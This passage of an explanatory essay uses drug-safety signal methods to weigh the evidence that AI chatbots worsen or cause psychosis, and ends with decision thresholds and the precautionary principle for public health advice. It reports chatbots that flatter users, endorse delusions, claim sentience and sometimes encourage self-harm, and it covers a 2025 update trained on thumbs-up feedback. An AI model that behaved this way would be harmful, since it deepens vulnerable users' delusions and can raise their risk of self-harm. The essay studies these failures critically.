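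A ratio of 4 does not mean that drug X quadruples the risk of hepatitis. Both shares depend on what people choose to report, so the ratio can change even if nothing changes for patients. Suppose another drug, already notorious for liver damage, brings in 900 more hepatitis reports. Hepatitis then makes up about 1.4% of reports for other drugs, drug X's ratio falls to about 1.4, and the alert disappears. Pariente, Didailler and colleagues (2010), in *A potential competition bias in the detection of safety signals*, used French reports to investigate this kind of masking. Kefala, Painter and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset*, note that current statistical methods also produce a substantial proportion of false alerts, and that regulators must spend time and money checking each one.

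Chatbots have no good equivalent of the table's bottom row. A drug database holds reports about thousands of products, sent in through the same channels and sorted into the same categories of reaction. The emerging systems for reporting AI incidents collect little about other products. Analysts could compare one chatbot with the rest, but that would miss any harm that all chatbots share. Comparing chatbots with video games or social media would be more informative if people reported psychosis as readily after using those, but they almost certainly do not.

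Publicity is a large part of the reason. *GLP‐1 receptor agonists and serious adverse events*, a safety review of a group of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, lists media attention among the influences on spontaneous reports, alongside heavy under-reporting and an unknown number of patients exposed. News stories about chatbots and psychosis prompt people to come forward, as the Danish patient did, so reports can increase even when the harm does not. In the blood-disorder example, publicity that raised the share of cases reported from 10% to 40% would raise the expected number of reports from 0.5 to 2. At least three reports would then arise by coincidence about 32% of the time, so three would no longer justify an alert, as they did before the publicity.

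### Three reports from Iceland

Two recent signals about GLP-1 drugs, which imitate a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and appetite, show how important it is to have a comparison group. In July 2023 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) began a review after Iceland's regulator sent it three cases. *Risk of suicidal thoughts with popular weight-loss drugs being investigated* (Murez, 2023) reports that one patient had suicidal thoughts after taking semaglutide and another after taking liraglutide. A third, also on liraglutide, had thoughts of self-injury.

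Authorities soon had about 150 reports. EMA (2023) compared these with more than 20 million patient-years of use. At a deliberately low guess of one person in 1,000 having suicidal thoughts in a given year, 20 million patient-years would include 20,000 coincidental cases. The 150 reports could have been a small sample of those, or some could have described harm caused by the drugs.

Reading the cases more carefully might not have helped. The review of GLP-1 safety describes a trial of another drug in the group, albiglutide. Investigators who did not know which patients had received the drug judged that the treatment had caused five deaths, but three of those five patients had been taking a placebo.

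Reports kept arriving after the review became news. British regulators had five in late July 2023, according to BioSpace's *EMA Requests More Data from GLP-1 Drugmakers in Suicidal Ideation, Self-Harm Probe*. By the time the EMA reached its conclusion the following April, they had 28 for semaglutide and 23 for liraglutide, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *EMA finds no link between GLP-1 receptor agonists and suicidal thoughts*. Growing use of the drugs may explain some of the increase, and the two counts may not cover quite the same products, but publicity probably contributed. The EMA's safety committee still concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link, The Pharmacist reported.

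The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took longer. Its first review of the trials found no association, but there were too few cases to rule one out. It then pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behaviour. It also followed 2.2 million people with diabetes who had started either a GLP-1 drug or a different type of diabetes drug, and found no difference in intentional self-harm. In January 2026, the FDA asked manufacturers to remove the suicide warning from the three GLP-1 weight-loss products that carried one (FDA, 2026).

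That warning had been on the products since their approval because the FDA had seen such reports with older weight-loss medicines, not because of the Icelandic cases. pharmaphorum's *FDA seeks changes to GLP-1, flu shot labels* reports that the same drugs carried no such warning in Europe. Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), made its warnings about possible suicidal thoughts consistent across the whole group of drugs, according to a related notice listed with TGA's *GLP-1 RAs and rare vision disorder*. So the American warning looks like a false alarm, while the European review ended without a warning. The FDA took two and a half years from the start of its investigation to reach its conclusion, using trial data and insurance records that have no equivalent for chatbots.

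### A rare eye disorder

The second signal concerned NAION (nonarteritic anterior ischaemic optic neuropathy), in which reduced blood flow to the optic nerve causes sudden, painless loss of vision in one eye. The loss can be permanent. About 2 to 10 in 100,000 people over 50 develop NAION each year, so coincidental cases are much less common than coincidental cases of suicidal thoughts.

This time a comparison group was available almost from the start. A study of patients seen by specialists at one academic centre was published in July 2024. Among patients with diabetes, those taking semaglutide had about four times the risk of NAION of similar patients on other drugs (confidence interval 1.6 to 11.3). Among overweight patients, the risk was nearly eight times as high (2.2 to 26.4). Both intervals were very wide. The Danish Medicines Agency received its first patient reports that summer.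 After two studies of Danish health registers, it urged the EMA to open a separate review, according to the agency's *PRAC assesses that NAION could be a very rare side effect*.

The Danish agency had 28 reports by the end of May 2025. Britain has more than ten times as many people, but its regulator received only three suggestive reports about the same drug between 2018 and August 2025, according to Pharmacy Business. Differences in how many people take the drug may explain part of the gap, but Danish doctors had also heard a great deal about the suspicion. The British reports alone would have given little reason to worry.

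In June 2025 the EMA concluded that the eye condition NAION was a very rare side effect of semaglutide. Large studies suggested that the drug roughly doubled the risk, adding about one case for every 10,000 people who took it for a year, according to *PRAC concludes eye condition NAION is a very rare side effect* (EMA, 2025). *TGA issues GLP-1 RA class-wide safety update* (Attwooll, 2026) reports that Australia issued a warning for the whole class of GLP-1 drugs in July 2026. The FDA required one too on 9 November 2026, according to its *MedWatch Alert* (2026).

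The evidence behind the American decision was far from conclusive. Pharmacy Times' *FDA Requires Class-Wide GLP-1 RA Labeling Changes for Potential NAION Risk* (2026) describes an analysis of 126 trials with 134,253 patients, which found 15 probable cases, ten in patients on GLP-1 drugs and five in patients on placebo. If the drugs had no effect, about eight of the 15 would be expected in GLP-1 patients, given how long each group was in the trials, and ten or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. In insurance data, patients on GLP-1 drugs had a 43% higher risk than patients on one type of diabetes drug, which was just statistically significant, and a 19% higher risk than patients on another, which was not significant. Animal studies found no mechanism. However, other well-conducted studies had consistently found a higher risk, and the FDA called the risk "potential".

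The estimate fell from between four and eight times the risk to about double, and then to less than double in the FDA's own data. Estimates often shrink like this when a signal attracted attention because the first result was striking. The first estimate was a reasonable basis for investigating, but it would have been a poor basis for telling patients how much danger they were in.

The FDA could still justify its warning because the advice places little burden on patients. They should seek help at once if they suddenly lose vision, and doctors should consider stopping the drug if NAION develops. The agency did not tell everyone else to stop taking a useful medicine.

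In both cases, the outcome depended on studies that compared people who took the drugs with people who did not, rather than on the number of reports. About 150 reports of suicidal thoughts led to no new warning, while a much smaller number of eye cases preceded a warning in Europe, Australia and the United States.

### Why official signals do better than raw reports

*Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) traces 603 potential signals that the FDA published between 2008 and 2019 from its database of side-effect reports. By December 2021 the agency had resolved 413 of them (68.5%), and 322 of those (78%) had led to regulatory action. Nearly all the actions included a change to the drug's labelling, and 59 of the resolved signals led to a public communication. These figures may not provide a general success rate for signals that can be applied to reports about chatbots.

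But regulatory action does not prove that a drug caused the harm. For signals from 2014 and 2015, the study also looked for other evidence. It found relevant published research on 57 resolved signals, and at least one study corroborated the FDA's decision for 17 of them (30%). The FDA's monitoring programme had assessed four signals and corroborated none of the FDA's decisions on them. The study suggests that the FDA may have acted on unpublished evidence, or that signals need more thorough evaluation. Both could be true, and a decision without published support may still have been correct.

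The 78% and the 30% describe signals that FDA staff had already judged worth announcing after looking for patterns in the reports, so neither is the chance that a new anecdote is right. The agency receives more than two million reports a year, according to Medical Xpress (2022), and it listed a median of 48 signals a year. Several reports can support one signal, and many describe known side effects, so the agency did not reject two million separate suspicions. Even so, applying the signals' success rate to unscreened reports would be like estimating a job applicant's chances from the finalists' success rate.

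Later evidence verified 7 of Venning's 19 doubtful anecdotes. These are a closer match for a published case of chatbot psychosis, though medical editors had selected them too. Newspaper stories and social media posts have passed even less screening. If psychiatrists obtained the chat log, checked for drugs and lost sleep, and found several similar patients whose illness followed use of the same model version, their finding would be more like an FDA signal. It would deserve more confidence than the first report, but they couldn't work out how much more from the percentages above.

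## What the reports about chatbots and mental health show

Researchers have studied chatbots and mental health using support-group reports, hospital records, chat logs and company data. Hardly any of these studies have the kind of comparison group that resolved the two signals about GLP-1 drugs. But the sources have different weaknesses, so a finding that appears in several deserves more trust than a finding that appears in only one.

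### Accounts from a support group

The Human Line Project is a support group for people who feel that a chatbot has harmed them. Between August 2025 and February 2026 it collected accounts through a form on its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the 185 accounts with enough detail. Users wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote the remaining 90.

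Clinicians working in pairs found delusions in 102 of the 185 accounts (55%). The most common theme, found in 47 accounts, was a belief that the AI was conscious. In 50 of the 102, the chatbot had reportedly validated the person's beliefs. The true number may be higher, because the form for relatives had no question about whether the chatbot had agreed. The 185 accounts also described 39 hospital admissions, 31 lost jobs and four deaths by suicide.

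Only 32% of the accounts mentioned an earlier mental illness, but this may be an undercount because the form for relatives had no question about earlier diagnoses. Among users describing themselves, 52 of 95 (55%) had a psychiatric diagnosis, and eight had a psychotic disorder. The raters suspected a new illness in 83 of the 185 cases, but they often disagreed about this. Their agreement was 0.35 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

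In most of the 86 accounts that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that OpenAI released an unusually sycophantic update that April, but also that chatbot use was growing. The reporting form may explain part of the peak, because it opened in August 2025 and people tend to report recent events.

Everyone in this sample blamed a chatbot and chose to say so. The accounts help show what the suspected harm looks like, and Morrin and colleagues call their findings preliminary signal detection. One co-author heads the support group and two receive research funding from OpenAI, so the competing interests don't all favor the same conclusion.

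### Patients' records

Hospital notes depend less on who chooses to come forward. Østergaard's group searched the Danish records for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and likely misspellings, and found them in the notes of 126 patients. Chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences for the illness of 38 of these patients, according to Aarhus University. Eleven of the 38 cases involved delusions, six suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five eating disorders.

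The search could find only what clinicians happened to write down, because nobody had systematically asked the Danish patients about chatbots. The number of relevant notes rose over time, but Østergaard thinks growing staff awareness explains part of the increase.

The Vanderbilt review looked more closely at psychosis. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 for AI-related words and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. That left 73 people, in three groups:

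- 28 had used a chatbot in a way that seemed to worsen their psychosis, which the researchers called AI psychosis;
- 17 had used one neutrally, for example to look up recipes;
- 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

In the first group, 17 of the 28 patients (60.7%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 neutral users (17.6%). Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. The difference could also come from what doctors ask. A doctor looking for the cause of a first episode may well ask about chatbots, but has less reason to ask a patient whose symptoms are already explained by 20 years of schizophrenia.

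Patients in a first psychotic episode may also have had earlier psychiatric problems. Of the 28 patients, 25 had a history of psychiatric medication, so at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients must have had one, although the records may include drugs they received during that episode. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had brought on new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. The rating system has not been clinically validated, but the difference is large.

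The 28 harmful cases and 17 neutral ones do not show that chatbot use usually harms people with psychosis, because clinicians have much more reason to record that a chatbot told a patient he was a prophet than that it helped him plan dinner.

### Chat logs

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages collected from 19 users who reported psychological harm, many of whom came from the same support group. The researchers defined 28 behaviours and had a language model label each message. On a sample of 560 messages, its labels matched the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time.

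Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of users' messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages and implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. Moore and colleagues give the share of sycophantic chatbot messages as more than 70% in one part of their paper and more than 80% in another.

The chatbots responded inconsistently to users in crisis. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged them only 16.7% of the time. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

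Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message from either the user or the chatbot. Affection from the chatbot may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have talked longer and become affectionate. The study has no logs from heavy users who stayed well, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions. It therefore can't show which of these behaviours are more common in harmful conversations than in harmless ones.

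Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from the same 19 people to test whether the chatbots influenced the users or only reflected what the users already believed. In their statistical model, each delusional message raises the odds that later messages will be delusional, and the effect fades with each turn. After *t* turns, the remaining influence is βe<sup>−λt</sup>, where β is the initial strength and λ is the speed of decay. The model estimates both numbers for four kinds of influence:

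| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life in turns | Strength after three turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.42 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 0.56 |

Users had a strong but very brief effect on the chatbots, while the chatbots' effect on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. Because delusional messages often came close together, their effects accumulated, and the chatbots' influence on their own later messages became the largest of the four effects. If this pattern is real, starting a new conversation might help break it, provided the chatbot does not carry memories over.

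The model fitted the data much worse when it left out the chatbot's influence on the user. Mehta and colleagues note that this shows a dependence over time, which a causal effect would produce but other things could too. Suppose a man becomes steadily more manic during an evening, and both his messages and the chatbot's replies grow more delusional. A reply may then help predict his next message only because it contains information about his state that a yes-or-no label on his previous message missed.

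These log studies and the King's College analysis all recruited through the Human Line Project, and two of the three use the same 19 people, so they should not count as three independent confirmations.

### Four days in April 2025

The sycophantic update that Morrin and colleagues mention was a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

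The company said early on that several changes had combined badly. One of them rewarded the model during training for responses that users had given a thumbs-up. This weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision. The testers could not quantify their impression, and the figures that outweighed it mostly measured whether people liked the model. People tend to like flattery, so those figures were poorly suited to detecting the problem.

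Comparing model versions would give the most informative evidence about cause, but the episode is hard to use for this because the update was in service for only about four days and the support-group accounts give only the month in which the harm began. At Vanderbilt, 24 of the 28 cases were recorded after GPT-4o first came out in May 2024. This is only weak evidence that the model caused harm, because that period makes up more than half of the time the study covers and chatbot use was growing throughout.

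### What OpenAI's percentages measure

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, with 800 million weekly users at the time, this meant roughly 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in the second.

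These percentages describe who uses ChatGPT, and they would be above zero even if it had no effect on anyone. To take invented figures, if 0.5% of users have a psychotic illness and one in seven of them reveals it in a message in a given week, the weekly figure is 0.07%, whether ChatGPT caused none of those illnesses or all of them.

The detection is also uncertain. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. Among a million users, 0.07% is 700 people. If the system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, about 500 of those 700 would be false positives. The system would also miss anyone who was psychotic but wrote only about work. Au Yeung and colleagues note that nobody outside the company has validated the figures, and that the figures do not separate delusions linked to AI from other psychosis.

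The figures are still useful for planning. If they are even roughly right, many people in crisis talk to ChatGPT each week, and small improvements in its replies could matter a great deal.

### One attempt at a rate

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, tried in 2025 to estimate how often chatbots are linked to new delusions. For *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, published on Astral Codex Ten, he surveyed 4,156 of his readers without telling them the topic in advance. He asked whether they or anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis, counting family, co-workers and their 100 closest friends as close. He assumed this covered 150 people per reader, or 623,400 in all. Readers reported 77 cases, about one in 8,000. Since chatbots had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to one in 10,000.

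He checked the method by asking how many of the same contacts had an identical twin or were called Michael. The answers came close to the known rates (0.3% against 0.4% for twins, and 1.2% against 1.3% for Michaels), so the guess of 150 contacts was probably reasonable. But people are less likely to know which of their friends have delusions than which are called Michael, and they may mistake eccentricity for psychosis.

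Sixty of the descriptions were clear enough to classify and seemed to fit:

| Person before and after using AI | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| Had other major risk factors, such as drug use | 19 |
| No known risk factors, and became somewhat eccentric | 16 |
| No known risk factors, and became fully psychotic | 6 |

Alexander bases his strict estimate of one in 100,000 a year on the last group, which has only six people. Chance could easily have made it three or ten. The readers also volunteered the information about risk factors, so some of the six may have had a history that their friends did not know about.

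Alexander offered his numbers as order-of-magnitude estimates, and they are reasonable estimates of how often people notice such cases among those they know. Neither estimate measures how often chatbots cause harm. At the pooled background rate, about 166 of 623,400 people would develop a psychotic disorder in a year anyway, and many of them would be using chatbots, so six cases with no known risk factors could all be coincidental.

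The available figures look more comparable than they are:

| Source | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Aarhus University | 38 of nearly 54,000 (0.07%) | Psychiatric patients whose notes suggest harm from a chatbot, over almost three years |
| Bergson and colleagues | 28 of 215,712 (0.013%) | Patients in mental health care whose notes describe a chatbot worsening psychosis, over more than three years |
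| OpenAI | 0.07% | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania in one week, whatever the cause |
| Astral Codex Ten | 77 of about 623,400 (0.012%) | Contacts whom readers thought had AI psychosis, over about a year |

The two 0.07% figures match by coincidence, as do the two smaller ones. A share of patients over three years cannot confirm a share of users or messages in one week, although Bergson and colleagues write that their result "converges" with OpenAI's figures.

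### Experiments on people and on chatbots

Researchers can't ethically try to make healthy people delusional, so their experiments have to measure milder effects. Morrin and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Science* that found sycophantic AI made people less inclined to behave considerately towards others and more dependent on the AI. These effects are much milder than psychosis, but they support the idea that flattery affects the people who receive it.

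Testing the chatbots alone is easier. A study in *JAMA Psychiatry* found that ChatGPT often responds inappropriately to prompts that suggest psychosis, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations*. In August 2026 *Nature Medicine* published a clinically validated method for auditing chatbots in mental health conversations. *AI Psychosis* (2026), which makes no clinical claims, describes a test with simulated users built from old Reddit posts. Simulation harms nobody, but the simulated user and the chatbot are both language models and may reinforce each other in ways that a real person would not.

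Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, used real conversations instead. They gave newer models 589 excerpts from the chat logs of 18 people who had reported harm, and recorded how each model replied at each point. In the original conversations, 86.2% of the chatbots' replies showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. For GPT-5.4, the figure was 15.6%.

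That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the researchers had picked excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts, its rate was only 50.3%. The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is the fairer measure and still large. OpenAI's clinicians also found that an October 2025 version of GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. Case reports involving GPT-4o may therefore overstate the danger of its successors.

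But newer models were not always better. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and some models from other companies showed delusional behaviour in more than 60% of their replies. Longer conversations also made some failures more common. With 350 earlier messages added, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. This matters for advice because the people in the case reports had often been talking to a chatbot for weeks or months.

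### Evidence that chatbots help

Many people use chatbots because they find them helpful. In a nationally representative survey of American adults, cited by Moore and colleagues, 24% had used a chatbot for mental health. In the Danish records, 32 patients used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, nearly as many as the 38 with possible harm. Dupré (2026) reports that a 2026 review in *JMIR Mental Health* that warns of severe harms also cites short-term reductions in loneliness.

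In a randomised trial, American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a chatbot built on generative AI, and their symptoms fell significantly more than those of people on a waiting list. Random assignment makes this better evidence of cause than the case reports. But people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, which can make almost any treatment look better. A chatbot designed for therapy may also behave very differently from a general-purpose one. Østergaard has said he is not impressed by the trials so far.

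Reviews of many trials need similar care. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, which surveys earlier reviews, defines a chatbot as any program that mimics human conversation. This includes rule-based programs that follow a decision tree. These programs can't help build a delusion the way a language model can, so their safety record is weak evidence about ChatGPT's safety.

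The waiting-list comparison is realistic for someone who faces months without treatment and has nobody to talk to, but it overstates the benefit for someone who would otherwise have phoned a friend or seen a therapist. Moore and colleagues note that people who turn to chatbots for support often have mental health conditions and limited access to care, so the people who most need the benefit may also face the greatest risk.

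Case reports are particularly misleading about this balance. Suppose that, of the estimated 1.2 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning, the chatbot talks one in 10,000 out of an attempt and pushes one in 20,000 into one. It would prevent 120 attempts a week and cause 60. Some of the 60 would reach newspapers and courts, but hardly anyone would hear about the 120. If the two rates were reversed, the chatbot would cause more attempts than it prevented, but the news coverage might look much the same.

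### How far the evidence goes

The best-supported conclusion is that chatbots can worsen symptoms in some people who have a psychotic illness or are developing one. Clinicians in Denmark and Tennessee separately recorded such cases, and the Vanderbilt raters put most of their cases in this category. The logs show chatbots endorsing delusions at length, and the tests show that this behaviour was not limited to a few users. *The Parallel Consultation* correctly maintains that this kind of evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Some or all of these patients might have deteriorated anyway. But it would be surprising if persistent agreement from a trusted source never strengthened a delusion.

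The claim that chatbots can cause psychosis in people with no history of it is plausible but less well supported. The evidence is mainly the three Vanderbilt patients, the six cases in Alexander's survey and a few detailed reports, including those of the Danish student and the UCSF patient. Au Yeung and colleagues also observe that reported cases mostly involve delusions, with few hallucinations and little disorganised speech. If these were all cases of ordinary psychosis that happened to coincide with chatbot use, more of them should include hallucinations and disorganised speech. But people may be more likely to connect a chatbot with a delusion than with a hallucination, and 14 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients had a diagnosis of schizophrenia or bipolar disorder.

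The rate of harm is unknown. Measuring it would require following chatbot users and comparable non-users over time, or finding that the number of new cases of psychosis changed in step with chatbot use. The Vanderbilt paper is labeled a cohort study, but it searched existing records instead of following users and non-users. In June 2026, *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* still called for longitudinal population studies. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that some surveys link heavier chatbot use with worse mental health. However, distress can also lead people to use chatbots more. It is not even clear whether chatbots raise or lower the total number of suicides.

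## How probable the harm must be before advising

Doctors often treat patients without being sure of the diagnosis. How sure they must be depends on how harmful it would be to treat unnecessarily or to leave the disease untreated. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, a doctor may treat suspected malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill, but will want to be almost certain about a suspicious spot on the lung before starting chemotherapy. A health agency considering advice about chatbots can similarly estimate how probable the harm must be before a warning is worthwhile.

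### The action threshold

Suppose the agency is thinking of advising 100,000 people. Three quantities matter:

- *p* is the probability that chatbots cause the harm in question;
- *G* is the harm that the advice would avert if they do;
- *K* is the cost of following the advice, which people bear whether or not chatbots cause the harm.

On average the advice averts *pG* of harm and costs *K*. It does more good than harm if *pG* > *K*, which is the same as

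*p* > *K*/*G*

The ratio *K*/*G* is the action threshold. If *K* is greater than *G*, the threshold exceeds 100%, and no evidence about the cause can justify the advice.

*G* and *K* have to be in the same unit. The examples below use months of healthy life. An illness that ruins four months counts as 4, and giving up a pleasure worth one healthy day a year counts as about 0.03.

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer introduced this kind of threshold to medicine in 1975, according to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, which extends it to decisions other than treatment, such as referring a patient. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the original rule. A doctor should treat if the probability of disease exceeds *H*/(*B* + *H*), where *B* is what treatment gains for a patient who has the disease and *H* is what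 it costs a patient who does not. For advice, *B* is *G* − *K*, because people who avoid the harm still bear the cost of following the advice, and *H* is *K*. The two rules then agree:

*H*/(*B* + *H*) = *K*/(*G* − *K* + *K*) = *K*/*G*

Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), added a middle option, ordering a test, for doctors who are too unsure either to treat or to do nothing. An agency's nearest equivalent is more research, but the agency can give advice while the research is under way.

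Low compliance may leave the threshold unchanged. If half as many people follow the advice, *G* and *K* may both halve. But if those who follow it are mostly careful people at low risk, *G* falls by more than *K* and the threshold rises.

A false alarm also reduces trust in the agency. If that loss is *F* and occurs only when chatbots turn out not to cause the harm, the threshold becomes (*K* + *F*)/(*G* + *F*). With *G* at 2,000 and *K* at 400, an *F* of 200 raises the threshold from 20% to about 27%.

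### Three pieces of advice

The figures in this example are hypothetical. In each case, the advice addresses 100,000 people, and 10,000 of them change their behavior for a year.

An agency might advise people with psychotic or bipolar illness to avoid long chatbot sessions. Suppose each person who complies loses something worth about 1.2 healthy days, for a total of 400 months. If long sessions do worsen such illnesses, 500 of these people avoid a relapse that would have taken four healthy months from each of them.

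The advice might instead be that everyone should stop using chatbots for emotional talk. Suppose the burden per person is the same and that, if chatbots can make otherwise healthy people psychotic, the advice spares five in 10,000 people a first episode that would have taken ten months from each. This assumption favors the advice, because five extra cases would mean that chatbots almost triple the risk. At the pooled background rate, only about three in 10,000 people develop a psychotic disorder in a year.

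It might instead advise everyone to take breaks, and to stop for a while if their sleep suffers. Suppose this advice prevents half as much harm, but each person who follows it loses the equivalent of only about 45 minutes of healthy life.

| Illustrative advice | *G* | *K* | Threshold | Net gain if *p* is 30% | Net gain if *p* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with psychotic or bipolar illness avoid long sessions | 2,000 | 400 | 20% | +200 | +600 |
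| Everyone stops using chatbots for emotional talk | 50 | 400 | Not justified even by certainty | −385 | −375 |
| Everyone takes breaks, and stops if sleep suffers | 25 | 10 | 40% | −2.5 | +2.5 |

If the probability is 50% in every case, the agency should give the advice on long sessions and on breaks, but not the advice on emotional talk. The same evidence can therefore justify advice that is narrow or places little burden on users without justifying advice that is broad and burdensome. Even if it were proven that chatbots sometimes make healthy people psychotic, the advice on emotional talk would be justified only if *G* were also more than eight times as large.

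The probabilities also differ, because there is better evidence that chatbots worsen psychosis than that they trigger it. The chance that they worsen it is probably above 20%, which on these figures would be enough to justify advice like Østergaard's to people with severe mental illness.

The result is sensitive to the inputs, however. This table changes only the harm averted by the advice on long sessions and keeps *K* at 400:

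| Relapses avoided | *G* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 10% |
| 500 | 2,000 | 20% |
| 250 | 1,000 | 40% |
| 125 | 500 | 80% |
| 75 | 300 | Not justified even by certainty |

Two psychiatrists could agree that there is a 30% chance that long sessions are harmful and still disagree about the advice, because one expects it to prevent 500 relapses and the other expects it to prevent 250. More evidence about whether long sessions cause harm might not settle their disagreement.

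*K* matters as much. If taking breaks improves people's sleep and mood anyway, the net cost of advising them could be zero or less, and the advice would be worth giving however unlikely it is that chatbots cause psychosis. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a similar argument by Chisholm and Clarke for "dual purpose" policies, which do some good even if the feared harm never appears.

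### The precautionary principle

Many people who would never calculate a threshold rely on the precautionary principle, the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. It has weak and strong forms. The best-known weak form comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment. Applied to chatbots, the argument runs:

1. Chatbots may cause serious or irreversible damage.
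2. Scientists are not fully certain whether they do.
3. A lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against such damage.
4. Therefore, an agency should not reject cost-effective advice merely because the link is unproven.

The conclusion rules out lack of certainty as a reason for withholding advice, but it doesn't require anyone to give advice. It is compatible with any probability threshold below 100%, and the term "cost-effective" doesn't specify how large *G* and *K* are.

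A group of scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists wrote a stronger form at the Wingspread conference in Wisconsin in 1998. Their version leads to a more demanding conclusion:

1. Chatbots raise a threat of harm to human health.
2. When an activity raises such a threat, society should take precautions even if cause and effect are not fully established.
3. Those who promote the activity bear the burden of proof.
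4. Therefore, society should take precautions against chatbots, and it is up to the companies to show that these are unnecessary.

The strong form of the precautionary principle does not require the threat to be serious or the precaution to be cost-effective. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends it partly because it makes clear to firms that they must research the risks of their products. This argument has some force for chatbots, because the companies that run them hold most of the data about their users. But public advice cannot oblige a company to prove anything, so the argument supports regulation better than it supports a warning.

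The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) takes a position between these two. It requires "reasonable grounds for concern" and as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. Any measure must then meet six conditions, which an agency could apply to chatbot advice as follows:

| Condition | What it would mean for advice about chatbots |
|---|---|
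| Proportional to the chosen level of protection | Do not aim for zero risk, and do not address everyone if advising people at risk protects them equally well |
| Non-discriminatory | Do not warn about one company's chatbot and ignore another that behaves the same way |
| Consistent with similar measures | Compare the advice with existing advice on better-understood threats to mental health |
| Based on the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting | Count the support that people would lose, as well as the harm they would avoid |
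| Open to review | Keep the advice while the evidence is inconclusive and the risk seems too high, and change it when the science does |
| Able to assign responsibility for producing evidence | Say who should collect the missing data, which might be the companies |

The European Commission includes "recommendations for populations at risk" among the less restrictive alternatives that officials should consider. It also gives public health more weight than economic considerations. That rule is of limited help with chatbots, because much of the harm caused by the advice would also be to people's health. Someone who stops confiding in a chatbot may become lonelier, and the rule does not cover how to weigh loneliness against psychosis.

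### Whether the principle forbids everything

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, accepts the weak form. He calls it a truism, but a useful one because some people demand certainty before they will bear any cost. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until it was certain to be a problem.

He objects to the strong form of the principle, which he takes to require regulation of any possible risk to health, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. Every option carries some such risk, including doing nothing, so the principle forbids all of them. For example, it forbids the agency from giving advice about emotional talk with chatbots, because a suicidal person may then give up the only thing they confide in. It also forbids staying silent, because a chatbot may feed someone's delusion.

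Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks. They fear losses more than they value equivalent gains, and they worry about dangers that come easily to mind, such as those in the news.

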